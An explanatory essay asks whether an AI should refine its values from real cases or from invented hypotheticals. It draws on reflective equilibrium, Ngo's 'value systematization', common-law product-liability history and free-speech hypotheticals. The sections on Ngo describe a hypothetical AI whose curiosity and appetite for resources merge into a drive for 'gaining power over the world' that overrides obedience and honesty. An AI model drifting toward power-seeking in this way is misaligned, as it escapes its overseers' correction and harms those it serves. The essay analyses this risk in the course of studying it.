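# Should an AI refine its values from real cases or from its own hypotheticals?

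## Two ways of refining values, and the drift they are meant to avoid

Value refinement means revising what an agent values, or how its values apply, by reasoning about them. People do this when they argue with themselves over a promise, and an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can reason about its own aims could do it too. In case-driven refinement, the agent revises its values only when it must decide a real case, much as common-law courts have changed liability rules one dispute at a time. In armchair refinement, it reasons over principles and invented cases, with no new input from the world. Armchair refinement can go very fast, and the worry is that it ends with one short principle applied without limit. It is an open question whether real cases and a slower pace protect against this.

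Suppose an AI assistant helps a landlord with his papers and has promised to keep their contents secret. The papers include a gas fitter's report that the boiler in a flat the landlord rents out is leaking carbon monoxide. He plans to replace the boiler next month and has not told the tenant about the leak.

On the case-driven route, the assistant has to act that evening. It presses the landlord to phone the tenant, he refuses, and it sends the tenant a warning that mentions only the boiler. Then it records the decision and the facts that drove it: there was a risk to life within hours, the tenant had no way of knowing, and the landlord had already had a chance to act. Some months later, another user confides that his business partner is about to put her savings into a failing shop. The recorded decision is now a precedent, which the assistant must either follow or distinguish, meaning decline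 to follow because the new case differs in a relevant fact. The assistant distinguishes it because the partner's savings are at risk rather than her life, and it keeps the secret. After a few years, its promise of secrecy has a handful of exceptions, each of which came from a real case.

On the armchair route, the assistant generates a thousand variants of the landlord's case before it meets a real one. In some, the leak is slow or merely possible. In others, the tenant is a child, or a man who has threatened the landlord. In still others, the promise was casual, or the person who asked for it was dying. The assistant gives a verdict on each variant and looks for the principle behind the verdicts. Suppose that "disclose whenever disclosure prevents more harm than it causes" matches 940 of them. In most of the other 60, the assistant would keep a confidence, such as an old affair or a diagnosis,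 even though somebody would gain from hearing it. It can write exceptions for these cases or conclude that the 60 verdicts were mistakes. If it discards them, the promise no longer matters in itself, and the assistant will keep a secret exactly when silence would have been best without any promise.

### Reflective equilibrium

Both assistants are adjusting principles and verdicts to each other, which is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. John Rawls called it reflective equilibrium. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, a person begins with considered judgments, which are those made when well informed, calm and with nothing to gain. They then look for principles that account for those judgments, and revise whichever seems weaker until the two agree. In the wide form, which Rawls endorsed, they also weigh rival principles, arguments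 and background theories. The method doesn't require real cases. Thought experiments count like any other argument, and a person may drop a verdict to keep an attractive principle ("biting the bullet").

The method also leaves open how much the starting judgments should bind. Catherine Elgin gives them a presumption in their favour, since a set of beliefs can be coherent simply because its owner has ignored whatever contradicts it. Michael DePaul gives them no priority and allows for something like a conversion, in which someone reads Marx or Nietzsche and comes away with a different morality. Rawls accepted that where reflection starts and the course it takes may affect where it ends. In an experiment that Schwitzgebel and Cushman published in 2015, cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the order of the cases did sway professional philosophers' verdicts, and neither reflection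 nor expertise reduced the effect. An assistant working through a thousand variants also has to take them in some order. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, by Beisbart, Betz and Brun, has since turned the method into a formal model consisting of an agent's commitments and a theory that systematizes them.

### Value systematization

The temptation to throw out the 60 verdicts is an instance of what the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization. In *Value systematization* (2023), he defines it as an agent learning to represent its previous values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this to the history of science, where Newtonian mechanics became a special case of general relativity. Simplifying beliefs involves trading simplicity against fit with the data, while simplifying values involves trading it against preserving existing values and goals, which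 Ngo calls conservatism. A physicist whose theory is too simple will eventually get a measurement that contradicts it, but an agent whose value is too simple can check it only against its own older judgments, which it is already revising.

Utilitarianism is Ngo's clearest example. Utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and come to care mainly about maximizing welfare, a value that incorporates many of those intuitions and gives clear answers where they had been vague. They also have to accept many counterintuitive conclusions, so Ngo thinks the theory attracts people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. In his milder examples, concern for the people nearby grows into concern for a much wider circle, and scattered objections to the ways humans harm nature develop into environmentalism. He warns against drawing too much from these examples,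 because people probably feel a stronger urge to systematize morality than any other domain, while hardly anyone tries to derive their taste in food from a principle.

*Value systematization* describes a risk for AI systems that have a mixture of values. Training might give a system obedience and honesty, but also curiosity and a liking for more tools and resources. While all of these influence its behaviour, extreme misbehaviour would conflict with too many of them at once. But curiosity and the liking for tools could merge into "gaining power over the world", and the decent values would then lose their influence. Some features of training favour conservatism. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network, makes small local changes, so the network's representations of its values shift slowly by default. Other features favour simplicity, including neural networks' known bias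 towards simple solutions and the penalties on large weights that developers add. Developers might also reward a system for describing its intentions before it acts, which could teach it to prefer intentions it can justify quickly.

Ngo describes two ways that reflection could systematize a model's values. The model could reason directly about which new values would best summarize its current ones, which is the purest form of armchair refinement. Or training could distil into the model the thoughts it had while trading off goals in a novel situation. The second route complicates the hope that real cases will keep an agent moderate, because a new real situation can trigger the change it was supposed to restrain. Ngo compares this to a politician who may think seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election.

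He also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which values become more specific. Suppose an AI has learned to value acquiring resources, and its developers then fine-tune it in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing only money now earns just as much reward, and if that value is also simpler, the broader one may disappear. People do something similar when they set out to do good in general and end up caring mostly about one cause. Ngo sees some benefit in this, since a hidden bad aim that rarely affects behaviour might disappear. But concretization can also complete systematization. If all but one of an agent's values merge into a single broad one, the remaining value adds disproportionate complexity, and dropping it makes the whole set much simpler. The money example also suggests that an agent that refines its values from a narrow range of real cases may end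 up with values just as narrow.

The extreme case of this drift is the "squiggle maximizer", a hypothetical AI associated with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose values have become so simple that it wants only to fill the world with some tiny molecular shape. Ngo doubts that AIs would get that far. Earlier versions of such a system would find the goal alien, and if they were anywhere near as conservative as humans, they would hesitate to change so much. He expects early human-level AIs to be, if anything, more conservative than humans, because brains are short of space and data and have to simplify in ways that large networks do not. The simplest values also need not be about molecules. Simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already uses, and an agent that thinks in terms of people and institutions can represent "maximize power" about as easily as any molecular goal, and "maximize human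 flourishing" perhaps almost as easily. These are decent reasons to doubt that AIs would become squiggle maximizers, but much weaker reasons to dismiss the drift at issue here, since an agent that maximizes power, or even flourishing, with no exceptions has already drifted a long way.

A commenter on the essay raised a sharper objection, asking why an agent that cares about three things would ever swap them for a fourth that happens to summarize them. The agent might use the summary as a shortcut, but it would keep checking it against the original three. It would make the swap only if it valued simplicity for its own sake, and strongly enough to overpower its other values; "the simplest values are no values, after all", the commenter added. Ngo answered that unsystematized values are often not well defined. Someone with two rules that clash has no procedure for resolving the clash, and may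 not even know what counts as lying, so a capable mind will notice the gap and want to fill it. Another participant pointed out that a mind can fill it with less effort by noting that one rule beats the other in this kind of situation and letting the exceptions pile up, as they do in an expert chess player's judgment. The landlord's assistant did more or less this with its record of decisions. Ngo thinks it undesirable either to systematize values fully or to conserve them fully, and says that finding the right amount of systematizing would take a theory of cognition and morality that nobody has yet.

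### Why people simplify their morality

If the drive for simplicity carries that much of the argument, it would help to know where it comes from. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on these questions, offered four guesses in a comment on Ngo's essay:

- People want to reason explicitly about their values, for which they have to put them into words or symbols, and human symbolic reasoning copes only with short statements.
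- Moral philosophy is partly a status game, in which philosophers score points for theories that are simple and that agree with many intuitions.
- In everyday life people compete to show that they hold the values their community approves of, and that is easier when the values are easy to read.
- A taste for simplicity that works very well for beliefs may have spilled over into values, where it may or may not make sense.

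Dai was unsure how any of this applies to AI. Of the four, the limit on symbolic reasoning seems least likely to apply to a machine that can keep track of a principle with four hundred clauses. The pressure to be legible may be more likely to apply, if developers come to reward short justifications as Ngo imagines. None of these guesses depends on whether the cases are real or invented.

### Simple and extreme

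Simplicity and extremity are separate complaints about a principle, and they are easy to confuse. A principle is simple if it is short to state in the concepts the agent already has. It is extreme if the agent applies it without exceptions, even where it overturns many firm judgments. "Keep a confidence unless a life is in danger" is simple and fairly mild. A penal code of four hundred articles that prescribes death for every offence and allows no excuses is extreme but not at all simple. The drift that worries people ends in a principle that is both simple and extreme, which need not be a utilitarian one. "Never break a confidence" is also simple, and it is extreme because the agent would follow it even when that leaves the tenant asleep beside the boiler.

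Simplicity alone is not evidence of error. Widening moral concern from kin to strangers was a simplification, and Ngo counts it among the examples that fit well with conservatism. Firm judgments can also be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Singer argues that people recoil from pushing a man off a footbridge to save others because humans evolved among violence at close quarters, and that this history gives the reaction no moral authority. If he is right, a principle that overrides the reaction corrects a mistake. So a method of refinement that never arrived at a simple principle would be suspect too. But when a simple, extreme principle is wrong, it is wrong everywhere, and the judgments that might have exposed the error are gone.

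### Four variables and two claims

The landlord's assistant and its armchair counterpart differ in more than the source of their cases, and it is worth pulling the differences apart.

Pacing, a limit on how much or how often values may change in a given time or between new cases, is a separate choice from the source of cases. Real disputes reach a court slowly, but an assistant talking with millions of people could encounter more disputes over leaking boilers in a week than a court sees in a century. And an AI that reasons from its own hypotheticals could be limited to revising its values once a year.

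Either assistant might decide matters alone or submit them to other people. Philosophers have tried versions of the second approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit revised their theory of social disadvantage in light of interviews. A different proposal takes only the public's verdicts on particular cases, on the ground that philosophers' principles already influence their own verdicts. That is a reason to want outside judges even when every case is invented.

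The last variable is how strongly past judgments bind the agent. An agent bound by precedent has to follow its earlier decisions or distinguish the new case from them, while an agent reflecting in DePaul's radical manner may discard them all. This variable, too, is independent of whether the cases are real or hypothetical, since an agent can be bound by its verdicts on hypotheticals or free to discard its verdicts on real events.

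The claim under test is that real cases and a slower pace make an agent less likely to end with a simple extreme principle. A plausible explanation is that the agent needs to decide only the case at hand, on its facts, the people affected can complain, and the wait for the next case leaves time for their complaints to arrive. The rival claim is that the weight the agent gives to simplicity relative to its existing judgments matters more than where its cases come from.

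As an invented example, suppose a principle scores one point for every verdict it overturns and *k* points for every clause it contains, and the lower score wins. *k* is then the weight on simplicity. In the armchair example, the one-clause harm principle overturns 60 verdicts and scores 60 + *k*. If six exceptions would rescue all 60 verdicts, the seven-clause version scores 7*k*, so the harm principle wins only if *k* is above 10. Now suppose the case-driven assistant has twenty recorded decisions, two of which conflict with the harm principle, and one exception covers both. The harm principle scores 2 + *k* and the version with the exception scores 2*k*, so the harm principle wins if *k* is above 2. With *k* at 5, the armchair reasoner keeps its six exceptions and the case-driven assistant drops its only one. This is the reverse of what the claim under test predicts, and it happens because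 the armchair reasoner invented many cases that conflict with the simple principle.

The sum assumes, though, that an invented verdict counts for as much as a real one. If a recorded decision is worth ten points because somebody acted on it and somebody else relied on it, the case-driven assistant keeps its exception (10 points against 25). If a verdict on a hypothetical is worth only a tenth of a point, the armchair reasoner drops all six of its own (11 against 35). The two claims are hardest to tell apart here, because the source of the cases might matter precisely by changing how firmly an agent holds to its verdicts. To separate them, one would want to compare agents that differ only in the source of their cases. Legal systems seldom differ in that way alone. A court that hears only real disputes usually also moves slowly, has judges with no stake in the outcome, and follows precedent,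 so its moderation could come from any of these.

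## How liability law changed case by case: defective products and economic loss

In 1842, an English mail-coach driver could not sue the contractor whose faulty coach had injured him. In 1916, a New York motorist won damages from the company that built his car, although he had bought it from a dealer. Judges made this change case by case, without a statute requiring it. Their decisions are a good example of how real cases can refine a rule. A later line of American cases on purely financial losses in the building trade ran for thirty-five years without reaching a stable answer.

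Courts can work this way because an appeal court's decision settles a dispute and also sets a precedent. Lower courts must follow it, and the court that made it normally does too. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay comparing judges with AI models, Caputo (2026) quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who saw the core of precedent as sometimes making judges follow decisions they disagree with. The binding part of a decision is its holding, the ruling the court needed to decide the facts before it. Anything else a judge writes, including a made-up illustration, is a dictum (a remark in passing), which later judges may disregard.

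A court that dislikes a precedent can overrule it if it has the authority, or distinguish it, which leaves the old decision in force. A court may find decisions from other states and countries persuasive, but it does not have to follow them.

### From the mail coach to the motor car

In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Cardozo (1916) reviewed most of the earlier cases before changing the rule, and Willard Bartlett, the chief judge of the same court, reviewed them again in dissent. The line of cases starts in England with *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842). Wright had agreed with the Postmaster-General to supply a mail coach and keep it in repair. The coach broke down because of hidden defects, injuring Winterbottom, the driver. The Court of Exchequer rejected his claim because he had no contract with Wright. Lord Abinger, who presided, argued from hypothetical claimants. He said that if the driver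 could sue, so could every passenger and anyone passing along the road, and he could see no limit to the "absurd and outrageous consequences". The case produced a simple rule that a careless supplier is liable only to the person he contracted with.

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, made an exception in *Thomas v Winchester* (1852). A dealer in medicines had sold a druggist belladonna, a deadly poison, labelled as extract of dandelion. The druggist used it in a prescription and poisoned a customer, who sued the dealer and won. Chief Judge Ruggles kept the English rule but held that it did not apply here, because a mislabelled poison puts human life in "imminent danger" whoever ends up with it. To show where the exception stopped, he invented a case. A builds a wagon and sells it to B, who sells it to C, who hires it out to D. The wagon overturns because of A's gross negligence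 and injures D. Ruggles wrote that D could recover nothing from A, whose duty to build the wagon well came only from his contract with B.

The exception stayed narrow for thirty years. *Loop v Litchfield* (1870) concerned a flawed balance wheel on a circular saw. The maker had pointed out the flaw to the buyer, who wanted something cheap, and the wheel lasted five years before it broke. By then the buyer had leased the machinery to someone else, and the court held that the maker owed the lessee nothing. In *Losee v Clute* (1873), a steam boiler exploded after the buyer had tested and accepted it, and the court found the risk to others too remote. Legal writers criticized that decision, and a boiler seems no less dangerous to bystanders than a jar of belladonna.

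*Devlin v Smith* (1882) reached the opposite result. A contractor built a ninety-foot scaffold for a painting job, and a painter fell from it and died. The painter worked for the contractor's customer and had no contract with the contractor, but the court held the contractor liable, treating the case as fairly within the principle of *Thomas*. A scaffold, unlike a poison, is harmless unless somebody builds it badly, so the court had widened the category of imminently dangerous things without announcing a change. The same court added bottles of aerated water in 1908 and, in 1909, a large coffee urn that had exploded in a restaurant.

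Then the wooden spokes of a wheel on Donald MacPherson's Buick crumbled, and the collapsing car threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable supplier and had not inspected it, though a reasonable inspection could have found the defect. The company argued that the exception covered only things whose normal function is to injure or destroy, such as poisons, explosives and weapons. Cardozo replied that the scaffold and urn cases had already extended it beyond such things. He confined the boiler decision to "its special facts", explained the saw wheel as a risk that the buyer had knowingly accepted, and stated a general duty. Whatever the contracts say, a maker must make a thing carefully if it is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when carelessly made, and the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again. The old rule would have protected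 only the dealer, who was almost certain not to ride in the car.

Seventy-four years after *Winterbottom*, a general principle replaced a simple rule and its growing list of exceptions. The principle applied only if the danger was probable, not merely possible, and the maker knew that people other than the buyer would be exposed to it. Even then, the relation between maker and victim might be too remote for liability. Cardozo also declined to say whether the company that made the wheel owed the same duty as Buick: "We shall have to deal with it when it arises." Someone reasoning from hypotheticals would have had no reason to leave such an obvious question open.

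Bartlett thought that a bad wheel on a car moving at eight miles an hour was no more dangerous than the same wheel on a carriage, and courts had always refused claims against the carriage maker. If the rule was out of date, he wrote, the legislature should change it. He relied on *Winterbottom*, which did not bind New York, and on Ruggles's imaginary wagon. Cardozo worked through the real wheel, boiler, scaffold and urn one by one, but dismissed the old illustrations by remarking that some of them "might be rejected to-day". So courts do give less weight to a verdict on an invented case than to one on a real case. But here the invented cases, Abinger's crowd of plaintiffs and Ruggles's wagon, supported the narrow rule, and judges moved towards the general principle in response to real accidents.

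### How a legal category wears out

Edward Levi, a law professor at the University of Chicago who later became US attorney general, used this line of cases as a leading example in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1948). He thought lawyers reason from example to example. A judge notices that a new case resembles an old one, states the rule the old case seems to contain, and applies it to the new facts. Since the judge has to choose which resemblance matters, the rule changes a little each time a judge applies it.

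Levi described three stages in the life of a legal concept. In the first, judges compare cases and fumble for a phrase. In 1837, in *Langridge v Levy*, an English court let a young man recover from the seller of a gun that had burst in his hand, because the seller had lied to the young man's father about the gun. In 1851, in *Longmeid v Holliday*, a woman whose husband had bought a lamp that exploded lost her claim because the seller had not known of the defect. The judge contrasted the lamp with things that are dangerous in themselves, such as a loaded gun, and later judges adopted similar wording.

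In the second stage the concept is more or less fixed, and judges decide which new things fit it. They excluded the balance wheel and the boiler but included the scaffold, the bottle and the coffee urn. In the third stage the concept breaks down, because judges have stretched it so far that the word no longer explains their decisions. Once a coffee urn counts as imminently dangerous, so does almost anything that can hurt people when badly made. By 1916 Cardozo could dismiss the difference between "inherently" and "imminently" dangerous things as "verbal niceties".

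During the first two stages, this way of reasoning discourages grand principles, because a judge needs to decide only which earlier case the new one most resembles. No one has to say what makers owe to strangers in general, and anyone who tries must account for the cases already decided. Once the category breaks down, a general principle becomes attractive, and by then many small steps support it, even though the judges who took them didn't have it in mind. The scaffold court, for example, believed it was applying *Thomas*. An agent that builds up precedents in the same way could move far from its starting values without ever making a large revision.

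Levi's evidence also has a weakness, because he told the story knowing how it ended, and it fits his pattern unusually well. One well-chosen example cannot show how often a category that no longer works is replaced by a principle, rather than by another category or by confusion.

### Agreement without a theory

In the 1990s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a different restraint, which he called the incompletely theorized agreement. Judges often agree on who should win, and perhaps on a modest reason, while disagreeing or staying silent about the theory behind it. One judge may want manufacturers to pay because they can prevent accidents cheaply, and another because they have wronged the victim, but both can sign the same opinion. Sunstein thinks this suits courts because judges have little time and must keep working together. It also spares the losing side from hearing that its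 deepest beliefs are false. And a modest justification leaves later judges more room to change their minds.

In two product liability cases, some judges accepted the result without adopting the reasoning offered for it. In *Heaven v Pender* (1883), the English Court of Appeal held a dock owner liable after staging he had put up outside a ship gave way under a workman. Brett, the senior judge, proposed that anyone who supplies goods owes a general duty of care if carelessness would obviously endanger the users. His two colleagues agreed that the dock owner was liable but would not adopt the principle. In *MacPherson*, three judges joined the majority opinion in full, while a fourth, Hogan, agreed only with the result.

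A judge who proposes a sweeping principle can lose votes that a narrow ground would have kept. This pressure to rule narrowly depends much more on who decides than on whether the cases are real. A panel of judges with different philosophies would be just as reluctant to sign a grand theory about invented cases, while a judge sitting alone with a real case would feel no such pressure. A rejected theory can also influence later law. Cardozo quoted Brett's formula at length 33 years later and adopted its underlying principles, though he allowed that it might cover too much or too little.

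Caputo compares Sunstein with Ronald Dworkin, the leading defender of the view that judges should interpret the law in light of its principles. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can compare cases without a principle. A car resembles a carriage, as Bartlett said, but it also resembles a badly built scaffold, and examining the three objects will not show which likeness should decide the case. Sunstein answers that a low-level principle is enough. "Makers must take care over things that injure their users when badly made" can decide *MacPherson* without a theory of justice. That seems right for a single case, but over hundreds of cases, judges who never discuss the deeper theory may choose different low-level principles without noticing.

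### Why biased judges may still improve the law

Levi and Sunstein explain why judges are slow to generalize, but a cautious court can still make bad law. Economists call a legal rule efficient if it leads people to take the precautions that are worth their cost. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *The evolution of common law*, model appeal judges who care about something other than efficiency, such as favouring victims or businesses. Precedent constrains these judges, but with some effort they can distinguish it, which in the model means making the rule depend on a fact that earlier courts ignored.

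An invented example shows how this could help. Suppose courts have to decide when a dog's owner must pay for a bite. Each case has two scores from 0 to 1, one for the dog's fierceness and one for how crowded the place was, and every combination is equally common. The ideal rule makes the owner pay whenever the scores add up to at least 1. The first court looks only at fierceness and makes owners pay when it is at least 0.5. Its rule gives the wrong answer in a quarter of all cases. Half of these errors involve fierce dogs in uncrowded places, and the rest involve milder dogs in crowded ones.

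A later court now adds crowdedness to the rule. An unbiased judge would make the owners of fierce dogs pay when crowdedness is at least 0.25, and the owners of milder dogs when it is at least 0.75. This cuts the errors to one case in eight. A judge who leans towards victims sets both thresholds lower by some amount *b*, and the share of errors becomes

1/8 + 2*b*².

If *b* is 0.1, the new rule is wrong in 14.5% of cases, compared with 25% for the old rule. Most of the new rule's errors favour victims (12.25% of cases, against 2.25% that favour owners). If the judge instead leans equally far towards owners, the error rate is the same but most of the errors favour owners. If both kinds of judge are equally likely to hear the case, their biases cancel on average and the gain in accuracy remains.

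Gennaioli and Shleifer's central finding, which they call the Cardozo theorem, is that the law improves on average as it evolves, even when judges pursue personal agendas. Disagreement among judges helps because a judge who is content with a precedent has no reason to make the effort to distinguish it.

The dog example also shows the limits of this benefit. At a *b* of 0.25, the judge's bias erases the whole gain, and a stronger bias makes the law worse than it was before. If every judge is biased in the same direction, the biases never cancel out. A fact with no bearing on danger, such as the dog's colour, gives a biased judge a pretext without adding accuracy. A court that overrules the first decision by setting a new threshold for fierceness can never get the errors below a quarter, because it still considers only one fact. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010) draw the same contrast when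 they summarize the model in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, writing that distinguishing keeps the knowledge in earlier decisions and overruling loses it.

### A rule that did not settle

Niblett and colleagues wanted to know whether real courts converge on efficient rules. They chose the economic loss rule, which limits the liability that *MacPherson* expanded. In *MacPherson*, Cardozo had let someone who was not party to the contract sue in tort, the part of the law that deals with wrongs rather than broken agreements, but his reasoning concerned physical danger to people. In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), he refused to extend the duty to a lender who had relied on an accountant's careless audit. In *Greenman v Yuba Power Products* (1963), California's Supreme Court went well beyond *MacPherson* and stopped requiring people injured by defective products to prove that the maker had been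 careless.

Two years later, the same court set a limit on liability in *Seely v White Motor Co*. A truck with defective brakes had overturned without hurting its owner or damaging anything else, and the court held that he could claim his repair costs and lost profits only under his warranty. Under this principle, called the economic loss rule, someone whose loss is purely financial cannot sue in tort. If a builder fits windows so badly that the rain comes in, the owner can sue in tort for furniture ruined by the water, but not for the cost of refitting the windows.

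The researchers searched a legal database for construction cases from state appeal courts and got 1,171 results. They found no use of the rule in construction before the 1970s. After they removed irrelevant cases and separated disputes that had been combined in one appeal, they had 461 disputes from 1970 to 2005. (*The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, an earlier version of the study by Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2008), gives 465 decisions.) They read each opinion and recorded whether the court had applied the rule or made an exception. Almost all states accept some exceptions, such as fraud and damage to other property. The researchers classed the rest, such as a builder's duty of care to a homeowner, as idiosyncratic, meaning that other courts had rejected the same exception on similar facts.

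If courts were converging on a bright-line rule, all exceptions should have become rarer over time. If they were converging on the rule plus its standard exceptions, the idiosyncratic ones should have become rarer. Construction is a stable industry that works much the same way across the country, so the researchers saw no reason for the efficient rule to vary between states or decades.

Over the whole period, courts applied the rule in about 63% of the disputes, a standard exception in nearly 25%, and an idiosyncratic exception in the other 12%. Idiosyncratic exceptions fell to about 10% of cases by the mid-1990s, then rose again. Niblett and colleagues remark that they would have reported that the law had converged if they had written ten years earlier. The late rise rests on few decisions, since the study contains only 57 idiosyncratic rulings, and their upward trend from 1995 to 2005 falls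 just short of significance at the 5% level. It becomes significant when the researchers add 61 disputes in which a court accepted such an exception but found that the facts did not fit it.

New legal arguments do not explain the rise. Plaintiffs learned to allege fraud, which courts were willing to hear, and this accounts for some of the standard exceptions. But the idiosyncratic rulings mostly revived exceptions that other courts had already considered and rejected. Colorado's courts let a homeowners' association sue a builder in tort, while courts in neighbouring Utah refused on similar facts. California's courts made exceptions in 53% of their cases, but less often over time. Florida's made them in 40%, and increasingly often, while New York's made them in 16%. Regional differences, economic growth, the way states choose their judges and the judges' political leanings did not account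 for the variation.

Critics of case-made law complain that judges distort rules in response to the people in front of them, and the study offers only mild support for this. Courts made idiosyncratic exceptions in 17.6% of disputes between a weak plaintiff, such as an individual homeowner, and a strong defendant, such as a manufacturer, compared with 7.4% when both sides were strong. But the rate was also 17.6% when a strong plaintiff sued a weak defendant, although that group contains just 34 disputes. Sympathy for the weak cannot explain that result.

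Niblett and colleagues concede that each ruling might have been efficient given facts that their coding missed. They doubt it, partly because judges dissented in 19% of the cases decided on an idiosyncratic exception but in only 9% of those decided on a standard one. Whether the rulings were efficient, however, doesn't matter to the question of drift. The nearest thing here to a simple extreme principle is the bright-line rule with no exceptions, and the courts never came close to adopting it nationally. The drawback was that a homeowner's ability to sue a careless builder came to depend on which state the house was in.

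### What the delay contributed

Brett stated a general duty of care 41 years after *Winterbottom*, so New York's judges did not need until 1916 to think of one. In the meantime, they decided cases about a mislabelled poison, a scaffold, a bottle and a coffee urn, which had little in common except that somebody's carelessness made them dangerous to people who had not bought them. Four cases about poison would not have revealed that common feature across such different objects. The judges could have made the same comparison if the same disputes had all arrived within a year. The Cardozo theorem supports this, because the law in its model improves through new facts and disagreement between judges, and neither depends on how many years pass between cases.

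The building disputes allow a rough test of this, since the same 35 years passed in every state while caseloads varied. States with more cases made idiosyncratic exceptions less often. In states with more than ten cases, courts also made them less often after the first ten. This second comparison is weaker, because the passage of time could also explain the drop. The comparison between states avoids that problem, although states with many cases may differ from those with few in other ways. Even so, experience did not settle the law, since about three-quarters of the idiosyncratic rulings since 1997 came from states with ten or more cases. The passage of time alone helped even less. After 25 years of growing agreement, the courts began to disagree more again, and no change in the building trade explains why.

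Delay did help in one way, by giving other people time to respond. In *A Common Law for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Cuéllar (2019), then a justice of California's Supreme Court, describes the common law as a "drawn-out" application of broad social commitments to particular facts. In *MacPherson*, Cardozo could draw on treatises that criticized the boiler decision and on an article by the law professor Francis Bohlen that attacked the old rule. He could also cite lower courts that had applied the wider duty to a building, an elevator and a rope. A court deciding all its cases in one year would have had far fewer critics to learn from. But a pause helps in this way only if outsiders can see the decisions and comment on them before the next revision.

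Judges deciding at about the same time, with the same earlier cases to read, could still disagree. In March 1915, a year before *MacPherson*, a federal appeals court heard almost the same dispute in *Cadillac Motor Car Co v Johnson*. The plaintiff had bought a Cadillac with a defective wheel from a dealer, and the court ruled, over a dissent, that he could not sue the manufacturer. The case returned to the same court in 1919, when it could also consider Cardozo's opinion in *MacPherson*, and the court reversed itself.

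## Whether live disputes make worse rules than invented ones: free speech and the false cry of fire

In *MacPherson*, Cardozo gave earlier judges' invented cases less weight than their real ones. Three years later, the US Supreme Court decided *Schenck v United States* (1919), a real prosecution that people now remember mainly for an invented case. Charles Schenck, a Socialist Party official, had sent a leaflet to men drafted for the First World War, urging them to oppose conscription. A jury convicted him of conspiring to obstruct recruitment. He appealed under the First Amendment, which says that Congress shall make "no law" abridging the freedom of speech.

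Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the Court's opinion upholding the conviction. He reasoned that even the strictest protection of free speech would not cover a man who falsely shouts fire in a theatre and causes a panic. For Holmes, the question was always whether the words created a "clear and present danger" of an evil that Congress had a right to prevent. An essay in Reason calls the false shout one of the most famous hypotheticals in American constitutional law.

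Lawyers traditionally believe that judges make better rules when deciding a real dispute. Some legal scholars now think real disputes make the rules worse. Free-speech law is useful for comparing the two views because both invented and real cases have shaped it.

### The theatre and the corn dealer

John Stuart Mill used a different invented case to mark the limits of free speech sixty years before *Schenck*. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, and that this left opinion absolutely free. But he allowed that someone who calls corn dealers starvers of the poor may deserve punishment if he says it to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house. The legal scholar Blasi (2011) explains in *Shouting 'Fire!' in a Theater and Vilifying Corn Dealers* that the example was sensitive because tariffs on grain had long kept bread expensive for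 the urban poor.

Blasi examines what the two hypotheticals are supposed to prove and leaves aside whether they distort the law. But they direct attention to very different things. Mill's example draws attention to the occasion, because he thought the same remark about corn dealers could be punished when made to an excited mob but not when printed in a newspaper. Holmes's example has no such comparison, and it leaves out most of what made Schenck's case difficult. The man in the theatre expresses no opinion, he is lying, and the audience has no time to think before running. Schenck's readers got a political argument in the post and could discuss it or throw it away. On Mill's test, Schenck's leaflet looks much more like the newspaper than the speech to the mob. Mill's example also leaves out a difficulty, since the mob is already excited and nobody has to judge whether it is about to attack.

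Crooked Timber's *Falsely Shouting Fire in a Theater* (2013) traces Holmes's false cry of fire to a possible real event in a forgotten labour struggle. If that is right, Holmes removed the people and the quarrel from a real case and kept only the facts that helped his argument.

Without those details, the example can be applied to almost anything. Dershowitz (2018), in *Shouting "Fire!"*, recalls that the preacher Jerry Falwell used it after the Supreme Court overturned the $200,000 he had won from *Hustler* magazine over an outrageous parody. Falwell argued that if nobody may shout fire in a theatre, a "sleazy merchant" should not be free to attack public figures. But a parody does not put its readers in danger of being trampled. People who use the comparison also tend to omit the word "falsely", which the example depends on, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. The law usually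 does not protect statements of fact that the speaker knows are false, but a sincere opinion is not such a statement.

Free-speech law has since moved away from *Schenck*. In *Brandenburg v Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government may punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they mean to incite imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. This test is closer to Mill's example of the mob than to Holmes's example of the theatre. The law professor Ronald Rotunda concludes that today the government could only very rarely forbid someone to shout fire in a crowded theatre. American law protects speech broadly but makes many exceptions, and Shiffrin's *Qualified Absolutism, Categorical Balancing, and New Categories* lists them, including perjury, fraud, obscenity, copyright violations and some defamation.

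"No law means no law" is a simple, extreme reading of the First Amendment, and invented cases helped defeat it. *Freedom of Speech and the Common Law* (Hasnas, 2023) describes the usual argument against this reading, which is that people could then falsely shout fire in a theatre or make an incendiary speech to a hungry crowd. The theatre example disproved a principle with no exceptions, since that takes only one counterexample. But it also helped justify punishing someone for a leaflet, which was a poor comparison.

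### Schauer's case against cases

Holmes praised the common law in 1870 because it "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards". In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that this order tends to make the principle worse.

He starts from the fact that a court's rule will govern many future disputes. Even if the court only gives a reason, that reason is more general than the decision it supports, and later courts will take it seriously. To choose well, then, a judge has to estimate what those disputes will look like and how common each kind will be.

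People are bad at such estimates when they have one vivid example in mind. They judge how common something is by how easily they can recall it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Someone buying insurance the week after a hurricane will overestimate the chance of another. People also start from the first example and adjust too little, even after a warning, and they look for that example's most striking features in every later one.

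A judge also has to decide the case, with both parties waiting. The twentieth-century legal realists Jerome Frank and Karl Llewellyn thought judges found it very hard to ignore what seemed fair between the people in front of them. Schauer adds that a demanding task narrows attention, as when pilots who are busy with the controls fail to see another aircraft. He concludes that judges often choose a rule that gives the right result in the present case but wrong results in later cases they could have foreseen.

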